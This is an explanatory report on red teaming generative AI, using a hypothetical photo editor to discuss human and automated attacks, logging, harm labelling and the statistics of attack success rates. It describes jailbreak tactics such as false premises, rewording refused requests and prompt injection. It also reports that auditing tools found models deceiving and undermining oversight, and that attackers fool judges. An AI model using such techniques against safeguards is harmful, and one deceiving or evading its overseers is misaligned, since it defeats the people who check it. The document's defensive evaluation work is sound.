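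Asking a question with a false assumption often worked better than a deliberate trick. One participant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer. Qatar is not a significant iron producer, but the chatbot explained the effects by referring to the country's large reserves of high-quality ore. By contrast, telling a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts.

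Accounts differ on whether role play worked. The organisers' summary lists it among the successful strategies, but ITPro Today reports that the chatbots mostly resisted requests to play an evil twin or a kindly grandmother. Both could be right if harmless-looking stories worked and famous tricks did not. Readers can't tell from the data which company's safeguards held up best, because the organisers didn't label answers by company. The systems were also hard to compare, since some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied complete systems with extra layers of protection.

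The 2024 event was more procedural. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2024), reports that the organisers wanted to simulate a realistic evaluation and moved away from collecting one-off prompts. Participants tested a model together with its guardrail, and judges assessed the flaws they reported. This is close to what NIST calls a combination, in which experts check or improve what members of the public find.

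### What experts add

OpenAI has used outside experts as red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The DALL-E 2 red teamers found a type of indirect description that got sexually explicit pictures past the safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release. Testers of GPT-4o's voice features found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Scientists examined how well the o1 models could design biological experiments and how they handled laboratory safety.

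Experts are most useful where a layperson can't judge the answer. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked for bomb-making instructions, but the researchers couldn't know whether those workers were able to tell a working recipe from nonsense. Experts also tend to get more time. In the cases Feffer and colleagues examined, crowd members spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers described red teaming that lasted six or seven months before release.

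All this makes expert teams expensive, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that smaller organisations may not be able to afford them. They add that outside testers often have research or business interests, which early access to a model could unfairly advance. Pellam could hire a few specialists to study sexual images and deceptive edits in depth, and have a larger group of ordinary users try everyday edits.

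### Instructions, attempts and records

Pellam could tell its testers to look for anything harmful, or it could give each of them a specific harm and a person to imitate. Open instructions let testers find problems nobody expected. But when time is short, testers tend to try whatever is most likely to succeed, and Feffer and colleagues found that some kept returning to the same kind of harm. A sensible compromise would be to assign the severe scenarios from the impact assessment first and let testers choose what to try in the last few sessions.

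Testers should reword requests that the editor refuses. They should also repeat any request that works, because a generative model can produce different results from the same request. Pellam should supply photographs of adults who have consented to this use, so that the test doesn't create abusive images of anyone who hasn't.

OpenAI asks testers to record the request, the output, the type of harm, a severity rating and any context needed to understand the problem. Pellam's log might state that the editor blocked the first four requests to undress a test subject, that the fifth succeeded, and that repeating the fifth 20 times produced three more nude images. The log should also give the version of the editor and the safeguards that were switched on. Engineers need the four failures to see how much persistence the attack took, and the repeats to tell whether its success was a fluke.

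### Deciding what counts as harmful

Reviewers often disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues took 1,000 of their conversations and had three people other than the attacker rate each one. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With the attacker's own rating included, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. The attackers had rated about 35% of their own attempts as successful, and other judges might well have given a different figure.

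People disagree about some harms much more than others. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers by whether people would generally agree that the output was harmful. Sixty-nine dealt only with disputed risks, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with risks that Feffer and colleagues considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information. Pellam will meet both kinds. A nude image of a colleague made without her consent is clearly harmful, but one reviewer may see the politician in handcuffs as satire and another may see it as disinformation.

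Written rules make such decisions more consistent, though testers will also find cases that the rules don't cover. After a campaign, OpenAI's staff check which examples fall under an existing policy. For the rest, they decide whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave. At Microsoft, an AI judge works well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains explicit sexual content, but specialists have to assess replies in fields such as medicine. As in the impact assessment, Pellam should keep severity separate from how easily the attack succeeded.

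### Fixing the problem and testing again

Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. Testers can report a problem without having to solve it, but someone else must have the time and authority to fix it. Pellam's report should therefore name a person responsible for each serious finding and set a date for the retest.

Rerunning the original requests is the easiest way to test a fix but the least informative, because engineers may have blocked only those exact words. Testers should also try new wordings and check whether the fix causes new problems. For example, if Pellam starts rejecting every photograph with bare skin, it will stop the harasser but also a family that wants to remove a stranger from a beach picture. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used for its Phi-3 language models. They don't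 expect the work ever to be complete, but aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth to the attacker.

For DALL-E 3, OpenAI also turned some of its red teamers' prompts into a repeatable test. It used GPT-4 to generate many more prompts from them, then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 refused the prompts that broke the rules or rewrote them sufficiently.

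### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used public reports to study six red-teaming exercises. The study covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two generations of Anthropic's Claude, and the 2023 DEF CON event. The goals were often as vague as finding "harmful" behaviour, and the exercises varied widely in who took part, how long they had and which version of the system they attacked.

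Only half the cases included public examples of the harmful behaviour testers had found, and none included the full monetary cost. Developers also said so little about their fixes that outsiders often couldn't tell whether they had dealt with the problems. All six exercises uncovered problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The researchers concluded that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", meaning it reassures people without making them much safer.

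The finding about releases is weaker evidence than it sounds. A developer may find a fault, fix it and reasonably launch, and a public contest such as DEF CON was not set up to stop a launch. The researchers also acknowledge that companies may do more in private. In every case, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so the exercises were useful. The criticism applies mainly to companies and officials who claim a system is safe because it was red-teamed. To make such claims easier to check, the researchers propose questions to answer before, during and after an exercise, including what would count as success and who is responsible for fixing the problems found.

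Developers have since explained their methods better. The OpenAI and Microsoft accounts describe how the companies choose targets, give access and record findings, and both companies acknowledge limits. But the companies wrote these accounts themselves and included selected examples rather than complete results. Ahmad and colleagues themselves want outsiders to specify risk thresholds, and ways to hold developers accountable for what testers find.

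The EU's AI Act, adopted in May 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to disclose their adversarial testing. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most advanced models to red-team them, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Drawing on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, Singh and colleagues make the broader criticism that exercises on generative AI concentrate too much on prompting, whereas red teams in the military and in computer security also examine the organisation behind a system. The criticism is fair in Pellam's case, because prompting cannot reveal that nobody reads complaints at weekends or that the executive who signs off the launch gets a bonus for meeting the deadline.

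They also observe that public events let people judge systems companies have already built, but give them little say over systems still in development. The events do teach participants how these systems fail. Interviews and observation are well suited to finding such problems, but they can't establish how much more a broader kind of red teaming would find.

### Tests that may be illegal

Microsoft's red team includes child abuse content among the harms it considers, but testing an image generator for it can be illegal. A successful test would produce a child sexual abuse image, and making or possessing one is a crime in many countries. In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run such tests. In the United States, knowingly possessing such an image is a federal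 crime, so good intentions alone do not remove the legal risk to a tester.

Without authorisation, Pellam's team should not try to produce such images. It can check whether the editor blocks sexual edits of consenting adults, and separately measure how reliably the editor recognises children in ordinary photographs. Good results on both would be encouraging, but the safeguards could still fail when they have to work together. Pellam should list this risk as not directly tested, because readers may otherwise mistake the absence of findings for a good result.

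### Researchers without an invitation

Unlike the testers Pellam hires, independent researchers usually have only an ordinary account and no permission to test, so trying to get forbidden content out of the editor may break its terms of use. Pellam could then suspend the account or even sue. It might struggle to tell a careful researcher from a persistent harasser using only its records.

Feffer and colleagues describe a case in which researchers got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data. The researchers notified OpenAI and published their paper 90 days later. OpenAI made the attack less likely to work only after publication, and it also changed its terms of use to forbid such attacks. The rule may deter people from stealing data, but it also puts researchers who want to check the fix at risk.

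In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a "safe harbour", under which companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. The promise about accounts is harder to keep, because abusers could claim to be researchers. Pellam could address this by registering researchers in advance and giving them separate accounts, with test photographs and a private way to report what they find. It would have to accept applications from its critics, though, or it would again be choosing who tests it.

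### Strain on testers

Red teamers have to think like abusers and look at what the system produces, which can harm them psychologically. Ahmad and colleagues are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups, and recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health resources. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that testers need to be able to disengage when necessary.

In Anthropic's exercise, Ganguli and colleagues warned workers about the content and encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate. Those who reviewed other people's conversations could preview each one and skip any they did not want to read. They also had a shared chat channel, because professionals in the field had advised the researchers that social support could reduce harm.

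In an optional survey after ten tasks, reviewers generally reported little negative emotion and more positive emotion, and some told the researchers that the work was fun. However, people who found the work upsetting may have left before the survey or skipped it. The conversations were in text, and sexual or violent pictures may affect people differently.

Pellam could blur images by default, limit how long anyone works on the worst categories and let testers refuse a category without giving a reason. It should also pay testers for their time rather than for each harmful image, because testers paid per image lose income whenever they take a break.

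## How red teaming is automated

Language models can write attacks on other AI systems and grade the results. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains that supporters of automation argue it makes testing faster and spares people from distressing material. The paper warns that testers who rely too heavily on automation can lose the agency that makes their expertise effective.

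### The loop

Pellam could automate its attack on the photo editor with two extra models, an attacker and a judge. The attacker, a language model, writes an editing request for a test photograph. The target, which is the editor with its safeguards, returns a picture or refuses. The judge, a model that can interpret images, scores the result from 0 (harmless) to 1 (clearly harmful). The attacker uses the score to write its next request, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

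The score can guide the attacker in two ways. A program can copy the highest-scoring requests into the attacker's instructions as examples to imitate, or developers can use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the attacker to make it more likely to write requests like those that scored well. In both cases, the attacker should be a model without safety training, because a safety-trained model may refuse to attack.

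### Half a million questions

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind and New York University, introduced this approach. The researchers tested a chatbot based on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. Gopher also generated the test questions, and a smaller model classified the chatbot's replies as offensive or not.

The attacker first wrote 500,000 conversation-starting questions without any feedback, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacker for drawing offensive replies. In the most successful version, over 40% of questions did so, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Asking what someone would do if they were invisible often drew an offensive answer, so the training had led the attacker to repeat that question.

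Repeating an idea that worked is a sensible strategy if the reward depends only on success, because a new idea is more likely to fail. But repetition is of little use to a developer. Pellam could collect 10,000 abusive images this way and find that they all came from one gap in a filter.

Perez and colleagues limited the repetition by penalizing the attacker model for drifting too far from the original model. With a stronger penalty, the attacker succeeded less often but generated more varied questions. They also used automated attacks to find other faults, such as leaked training data and real phone numbers that the chatbot gave out as its own. In longer conversations, one offensive reply made further offensive replies more likely.

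### A reward for novelty

A more direct remedy is to pay the attacker for trying something different:

reward = success + λ × distance

Success is the judge's score. Distance measures how much a request differs from the most similar earlier attempt. To calculate it, a program converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and compares the lists. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much novelty is worth relative to success. Some invented scores for Pellam's editor show how much depends on the weight:

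| Request | Success | Distance | Reward if λ = 0 | Reward if λ = 0.5 | Reward if λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of an attack that worked | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| New tactic that usually works | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Harmless request unlike any other | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |

If novelty has no weight, the near-copy scores highest. A moderate weight makes the new tactic score highest, as Pellam would want. If the weight is very large, the attacker does best by asking for harmless edits that nobody has tried before.

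*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a sum of this kind. It adds two measures of novelty and a bonus for less predictable wording, and subtracts a penalty for straying from a reference model. An attack earns less novelty reward each time the attacker repeats it. However, *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards based on past attempts can encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training continues.

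### Separating the goal from the tactic

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI method that separates choosing attack goals from finding ways to achieve them. A language model writes a long list of goals, or extracts them from records of human red teaming, and gives each goal its own yes-or-no question for the judge. The attacker then makes several attempts at each goal and receives a higher reward for changing tactics between attempts.

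To compare tactics, the researchers remove the part of each embedding that reflects the goal. Two requests for satirical articles about different crimes then count as similar, because only the crime differs. The researchers also penalise long requests, since an attacker could otherwise appear original by adding irrelevant text.

Beutel and colleagues multiply the rewards instead of adding them, so the attacker can't make up for failure with novelty. In Pellam's example, the near-copy would get a reward of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, the new tactic 0.56 and the harmless request 0.

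The test of the method on GPT-4 Turbo used 654 goals that the attacker had not seen in training. Each trained attacker made ten attempts at each goal, or 6,540 in total. OpenAI's moderation model judged whether each attempt succeeded.

| Attacker | Success rate | Variety of tactics (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.05 |
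| Curiosity method | 69% | 0.21 |
| OpenAI's full method | 79% | 0.48 |

The full method seems a good compromise if success means getting any reply that the moderation model flags, which is what its 79% measures. On the goal-specific questions, the two versions trained to make repeated attempts succeeded only about 3% of the time. The attacker had mostly learned to get some kind of unsafe text, whatever its assignment. If Pellam used a similar attacker to look for misleading pictures of politicians, it might get a thousand nude images instead.

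Beutel and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker can earn rewards by fooling the judge, and that results varied considerably between training runs. The diversity score is flawed too. Attacks from the curiosity method scored as fairly varied but looked much alike to a human reader.

### Agents with a library and a plan

Later systems give the attacker more freedom. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes an agent that invents types of attack and adds them to a library. In the paper's test, the agent succeeded about as often using only its own attacks (78%) as using only attacks devised by people (75%). It did best with both, succeeding 82% of the time according to the paper's table and 86% according to its text.

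Google uses groups of attacking models in its routine testing. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the attackers are versions of Gemini with special instructions, and other versions act as judges. The tests cover unhelpful replies as well as policy breaches, which guards against making a model safer simply by having it refuse more. Google says the system has greatly shortened the time between finding a problem and mitigating it.

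Some agents hold whole conversations with the model they test. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool in which a researcher writes a short scenario and an auditing model plays it out with the target, simulating users and software tools. A judge then scores the transcript. Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 leading models and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and, closest to content risk, cooperation with human misuse.

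A target may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the conversations more realistic, along with 70 new scenarios. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, has over 170 scenarios and comes from a collaboration with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute.

The strongest results come from OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026). OpenAI trained an attacker alongside a varied group of defending models and rewarded the defenders for resisting its attacks. This also pushes the attacker to vary its attacks, because old ones stop working once the defenders learn to resist them. GPT‑Red specialises in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email or web page.

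OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That's a large improvement, but the model may do worse against attackers it wasn't trained on.

### Images and video

The same loop works for image generators if the judge can assess pictures. In *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (2025), a language model repeatedly rewrites requests, and rules turn the image generator's responses into preferences for training the language model. The researchers also adapted the method to video generators.

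In *AutoPrompt*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked image generators that other researchers had modified to avoid unsafe content. Their program wrote readable requests nearly 1,000 times faster than the earlier automated methods they compared it with. Readability matters because real users are unlikely to type the nonsense strings that some programs produce. Both methods start from text, but Pellam would also have to vary the photographs.

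OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) covers a product closer to Pellam's, since it can transform pictures that users upload. Outside testers first attacked it by hand. OpenAI then turned their thousands of conversations into an automated test, as it had done with testers' work on DALL-E 3. The test measures how often the system breaks the rules and how often it refuses requests it should accept.

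In September 2026, OpenAI ran a similar test on ChatGPT Images 2.5, using requests designed to produce forbidden images in every safety category it tracks. OpenAI counts requests that led to a safe picture separately from those its moderation system blocked. Pellam should keep the same two counts, which would show how heavily it relies on the final filter.

### People and programs on the same target

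*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security challenges, such as getting a language model to reveal protected information. Users who automated at least part of their attack on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. On some challenges that required creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were much faster than those who succeeded with automation.

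The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of automation. Users chose their own methods, and people who can write an attack program may be more skilled or more determined. The researchers also had to infer who was using a program. They labelled any session with ten or fewer requests as manual, so a person who gave up after three tries counted as a manual failure. Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, the company that developed the challenge platform.

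OpenAI reports a much larger gap. In a copy of an earlier prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%. Nine months earlier, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) had maintained that people consistently outperformed automated methods in evaluations of leading models. Automated methods may since have overtaken people, but the 84% is OpenAI's own figure for its own product. It also concerns attacks with a clear goal, and it's easier to check whether an agent leaked a file than whether a picture humiliates someone.

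NIST says in the Generative AI Profile that AI-led red teaming can be more cost-effective than human testing alone, and that people and AI may be suited to finding different types of harm. The claim about cost is plausible, since 500,000 conversations would have cost $750,000 to $950,000 at the rate Anthropic paid its crowdworkers in 2022. Automated red teaming still needs computing power and people to set it up and check the judge, but Anthropic says Petri can be used to test an idea about a model with only minutes of hands-on work.

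There is less evidence that people and programs find different harms. Perez and colleagues compared their programs' questions with a set that paid human adversaries had written. About 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from the trained programs and 2.3% from the untrained one. The programs were therefore better at finding ordinary-looking questions that drew offensive replies. This supports NIST's view that human and automated red teaming complement each other, though it shows a difference in the questions more than in the harms.

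Programs are clearly better than people at repeating tests, at least when they rerun a saved set of attacks. People's advantage in finding new attacks is less clear than it used to be. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reported that automated attackers tended to repeat known strategies or produce new ones that didn't work. But an early version of GPT-Red, an automated attacker, found a new class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1.

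People still have an important advantage in cultural knowledge. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) accepts that programs beat people on several benchmarks, but reports that the harms these benchmarks miss are concentrated in languages other than English and in non-Western settings. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that was not trained or tested specifically for other languages. The attacker could easily fail to produce an insult that depends on a local nickname or a religious custom, and the judge could easily fail to recognize one.

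### Harms outside the loop

An automated search finds only what its judge rewards. If Pellam's judge scores pictures only for nudity and violence, a portrait with lightened skin scores 0, and the attacker learns to avoid the requests that produced it. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that Microsoft's testers explore unfamiliar risks themselves, such as whether a more persuasive model could help someone manipulate others, and then develop ways to measure them. Pellam should have people review a random sample of the pictures its judge scores as harmless.

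The loop also misses harm that builds up slowly. Suppose a teenager asks the editor to make her face slightly thinner in every selfie for three months. A judge that sees one picture at a time would pass all of them, even if she ends up hating her real face. Petri's longer conversations don't solve this, because a simulated user has no self-image to damage. NIST suggests that developers collect reports from users about outcomes and harms after release, with their informed consent. These reports could reveal a pattern over weeks.

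Some images are harmful only because of who is in them. A picture of a woman in a swimsuit may be an advertisement if she's a model who agreed to it, but harassment if she's a colleague whose clothes the editor removed. The judge may be unable to distinguish the two from the finished image. Pellam can also give it the original photograph and the request, which would show that clothes were removed but not whether the woman had consented. User feedback wouldn't help much either, because the user is the harasser. Pellam needs a way for people who have never used the editor to report pictures of themselves.

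## What a red-team failure rate does and does not measure

Red teamers often sum up an exercise in one figure, the attack success rate. If Pellam's testers try 1,000 times to make the photo editor produce an abusive picture and the judge counts 40 results as harmful, the rate is 4%.

The same test results can give different failure rates. Suppose the testers wrote 100 requests and sent each one ten times, and the 40 harmful pictures came from 25 of the requests. Pellam could truthfully report that 4% of attempts produced a harmful picture or that 25% of requests did, and researchers use the same name for both figures. The rate also depends on which requests the testers chose, which version of the editor they attacked, its settings and safeguards, and who or what judged the pictures.

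### One try against 392

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that people often compare attack success rates that don't measure the same thing. They liken this to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, which would make the new treatment look better even if it were no more effective.

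One published study compared two ways to make Llama 2, a language model from Meta, comply with harmful requests. The new method succeeded on 89% of requests and the older one on 31%. But the researchers generated 392 replies to each request with the new method (eight under each of 49 settings) and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful. They generated only one reply to each request with the older method.

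Some arithmetic shows how much extra tries can matter. Suppose an abusive request has a 1% chance of getting past Pellam's safeguards each time someone sends it. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If a request has a 1% chance of getting past Pellam's editor on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% over 100 tries and 98% over 392. Pellam could therefore report 1%, 63% or 98% for the same request and the same editor. The higher figures are more relevant to a persistent harasser, and the 1% figure to somebody who tries only once. The tries would no longer be independent if Pellam suspended accounts after five refusals, because earlier results would then affect later ones.

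Pellam can't convert a one-try failure rate into a 100-try rate unless it knows how the successful attacks are spread across requests. Two editors could both fail on 1% of single tries. If every abusive request has a 1% chance of working on each try in the first editor, about 63% of the requests would work at least once in 100 tries. If one request in 100 always works in the second editor and the rest never do, only 1% would work, even with 100 tries each.

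Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this difference in their own experiments on Llama 2. They varied how randomly the model chose its words. The success rate for a single reply stayed at around 20%, except at the highest settings, but the rate for the best of 49 replies rose with randomness. The added randomness gave more requests a small chance of success instead of practically none, and many of those requests succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

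They also sent harmful requests with no trick to a small version of Llama 2. With 50 replies to each request and a high randomness setting, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The requests came from an earlier study, in which the best of 17 attack methods reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either, but much of the apparent power of an elaborate attack may come from repetition. Pellam's testers should repeat the plain request as many times as the elaborate attack before they attribute any success to the attack's design.

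### Harmful requests that aren't harmful

The same study used 160 requests that were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. In the category of political activities, it reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as failures to enforce an explicit prohibition. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the ten requests in that category. They judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were harmless.

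If a test counts answers to harmless questions as failures, a system that answers them will score badly. Pellam could make the same mistake by including requests to remove a sunburn from a bare shoulder in a holiday photo and counting each good edit as a successful attack.

### A thousand clean tests

Suppose Pellam repairs the editor and then runs 1,000 independent tests without a single failure. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 clean tests in a row would be:

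0.997^1000 ≈ 5%

Statisticians therefore call 0.3% the 95% upper bound, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The bound is about 3 divided by the number of clean tests. If the editor grew to 10 million similar requests a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures a day. The real number might be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 tests aren't enough to show that. Pellam would need 30 million clean tests to lower the bound to one failure a day.

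The bound applies only to attempts similar to those tested. If all 1,000 tests were attempts to undress someone, it doesn't cover the millions of other edits. Pellam's impact assessment assumed 1,000 abusive attempts a day, and at that volume the bound allows up to three abusive images a day.

The calculation also depends on the judge detecting any failure that occurs. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known problems (a recall of about 0.2). In one case, it flagged nothing. Monitoring transactions is very different from checking for abusive images, but the same arithmetic applies. If Pellam's judge caught only a fifth of harmful images, 1,000 tests without a flag would give an upper bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate, or 150,000 failures in 10 million requests.

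### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Judges also make the opposite mistake and flag harmless outputs. Pellam can correct for both errors if it knows how often each occurs. The method comes from screening for disease, where doctors want to know how many people are ill but have only an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

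Suppose the judge flags 8% of the pictures from a red-team exercise. Pellam knows from earlier checks that it catches 90% of harmful pictures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones:

(0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 3.5%

The true rate is less than half the observed one. Out of 10,000 pictures, about 353 are harmful and 9,647 are harmless. The judge flags about 318 of the harmful ones and 482 of the harmless ones, 800 in total. It classifies about 95% of pictures correctly, but most of its flags are false alarms because there are so many more harmless pictures than harmful ones.

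The calculated true rate depends heavily on the assumed error rates. It is 6.8% if the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless pictures, but 1.2% if the judge wrongly flags 7%. If the observed rate is below the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative number, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) rightly calls meaningless as a prevalence. Pellam would know only that its estimates of the judge's errors are wrong, or that the true rate is too low for this judge to measure.

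Pellam has to estimate the judge's error rates by having people label some of the pictures it has scored. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this and adds a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of labels. The sample needs to be large. If the judge wrongly flags 10 of 200 harmless pictures, its false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 9%. With an observed rate of 8%, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from zero to just over 6%.

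*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that correcting for a poor judge greatly magnifies any error in the observed failure rate. If a judge flags 55% of harmful pictures and 45% of harmless ones, the correction divides by the difference between those rates, which is only 0.10. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate then becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

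A judge's errors can also differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both truly fail on half of all attacks and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs of each. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones. For the second, the figures are 90% and 30%. The observed failure rates are therefore 46% and 60%, which wrongly suggests that the first system is safer.

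For Pellam, the two systems might be the editor before and after a repair. If the repaired editor returns more blurred or half-finished pictures and the judge misreads them, the failure rate can change even though the safeguards work as well as before. Pellam should therefore recheck the judge against human labels after each major change.

In suggested action MS-2.13-001, NIST recommends building "measurement error models" for pre-deployment metrics. The developer should estimate and document bias and statistical variance in its metrics, including those that rely on human feedback. The formula above is about the simplest such model, but no formula can show that a metric captures the intended concept. NIST wants the developer to show this too, and advises drawing on domain expertise for complex concepts such as hateful content.

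### When people and models judge

The correction works only if somebody knows the right answer. The crowdworkers who rated Anthropic's early red-team conversations often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.55 at best. If about 35% of their ratings were "success", as in the attackers' own ratings, a kappa of 0.55 means that two raters agreed about 80% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much better agreement. The researchers wrote a five-level scale and required the labellers they hired to pass a ten-example quiz before starting. They later rechecked 90 items and agreed with 95% of the labellers' decisions on whether an output was harmful.

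Clear rules and a quiz probably explain part of the difference, though the check covered only 90 items and the tasks differed. Agreement between labellers also doesn't show that the rules measure the right thing. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model went along with a harmful request, even when the instructions it gave would not have worked. This is a reasonable way to measure the model's willingness to help, but it overstates the danger of instructions that don't work. According to *JailMeter* (2026), some studies score how toxic a reply is and others how harmful it is, and a polite reply can be very dangerous. Raters' backgrounds may also influence their decisions.

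Pellam's picture of the politician in handcuffs has no "true" label until the company defines disinformation. The company could report a separate rate for disputed pictures like this one, along with the share of raters who called each one harmful. It could then keep the corrected rate for pictures on which nearly everyone agrees.

The evidence on model judges is discouraging. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared the decisions of four specialised judge models with human labels on 6,642 replies from four open language models under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. For example, one judge was right about 45% of the time on one model's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% on another's. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

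These mistakes inflated the success rates of some attacks more than others. One attack tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. With so many attempts, it is quite likely to get a harmless reply that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged replies to each request instead of stopping at the first.

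"Coin flip" is too harsh a description of model judges in general, because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The tested judges were also older open models, and newer ones may do better. The result is still relevant to red teaming, because replies that one judge has wrongly flagged are what an automated attacker learns to produce. Pellam should have people check a sample of its judge's flags before it publishes a rate.

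### From attacks to ordinary use

Even with a perfect judge, Pellam couldn't learn from red teaming how often the editor fails in ordinary use. That rate is an average of the failure rates for each kind of request, weighted by how often users make that kind of request. Red teamers can measure failure rates for the kinds of request they try, but not how often users make those requests.

Suppose Pellam's red team made 500 blunt attempts to undress a test subject, of which 1% succeeded, and 500 disguised attempts, of which 7% succeeded. Together that is 40 successes in 1,000 attempts, or 4%. The testers chose an even split because it was convenient. Real abusers may do something else:

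| Mix of attempts | Blunt | Disguised | Success rate | Abusive images a day at 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team's | 50% | 50% | 4.0% | 40 |
| Mostly blunt | 90% | 10% | 1.6% | 16 |
| Mostly disguised | 10% | 90% | 6.4% | 64 |

The editor is the same in every row. The table also leaves out the other 1,999,000 edits that Pellam expects each day. If one in 100,000 of these accidentally produced a sexual image, perhaps because the editor misread a swimsuit, that would add about 20 images a day. A thousand deliberate attacks provide no information about this rate.

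NIST's suggested action MS-2.5-001 advises developers to avoid extrapolating performance or capabilities from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments". This applies to reassuring results too, so if testers find no abusive pictures in a week, that doesn't show that such pictures are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues say their criticism doesn't apply to exercises that aim only to show that a failure can happen.

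Past use is one source of the missing data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a developer takes real conversations from earlier models, removes identifying details, has the new model write the next reply, and checks the replies for misbehaviour. The developer can publish the resulting forecast before release and compare it with what happens afterwards. Outsiders without access to the developer's records can start from public collections of conversations, though these may not resemble the developer's traffic.

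Pellam would find this difficult, because its existing assistant handles only text and has no record of photo edits to replay. Pellam would first need to run a limited trial, with users' permission to examine their pictures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also points out that simulation becomes less informative as failures get rarer.

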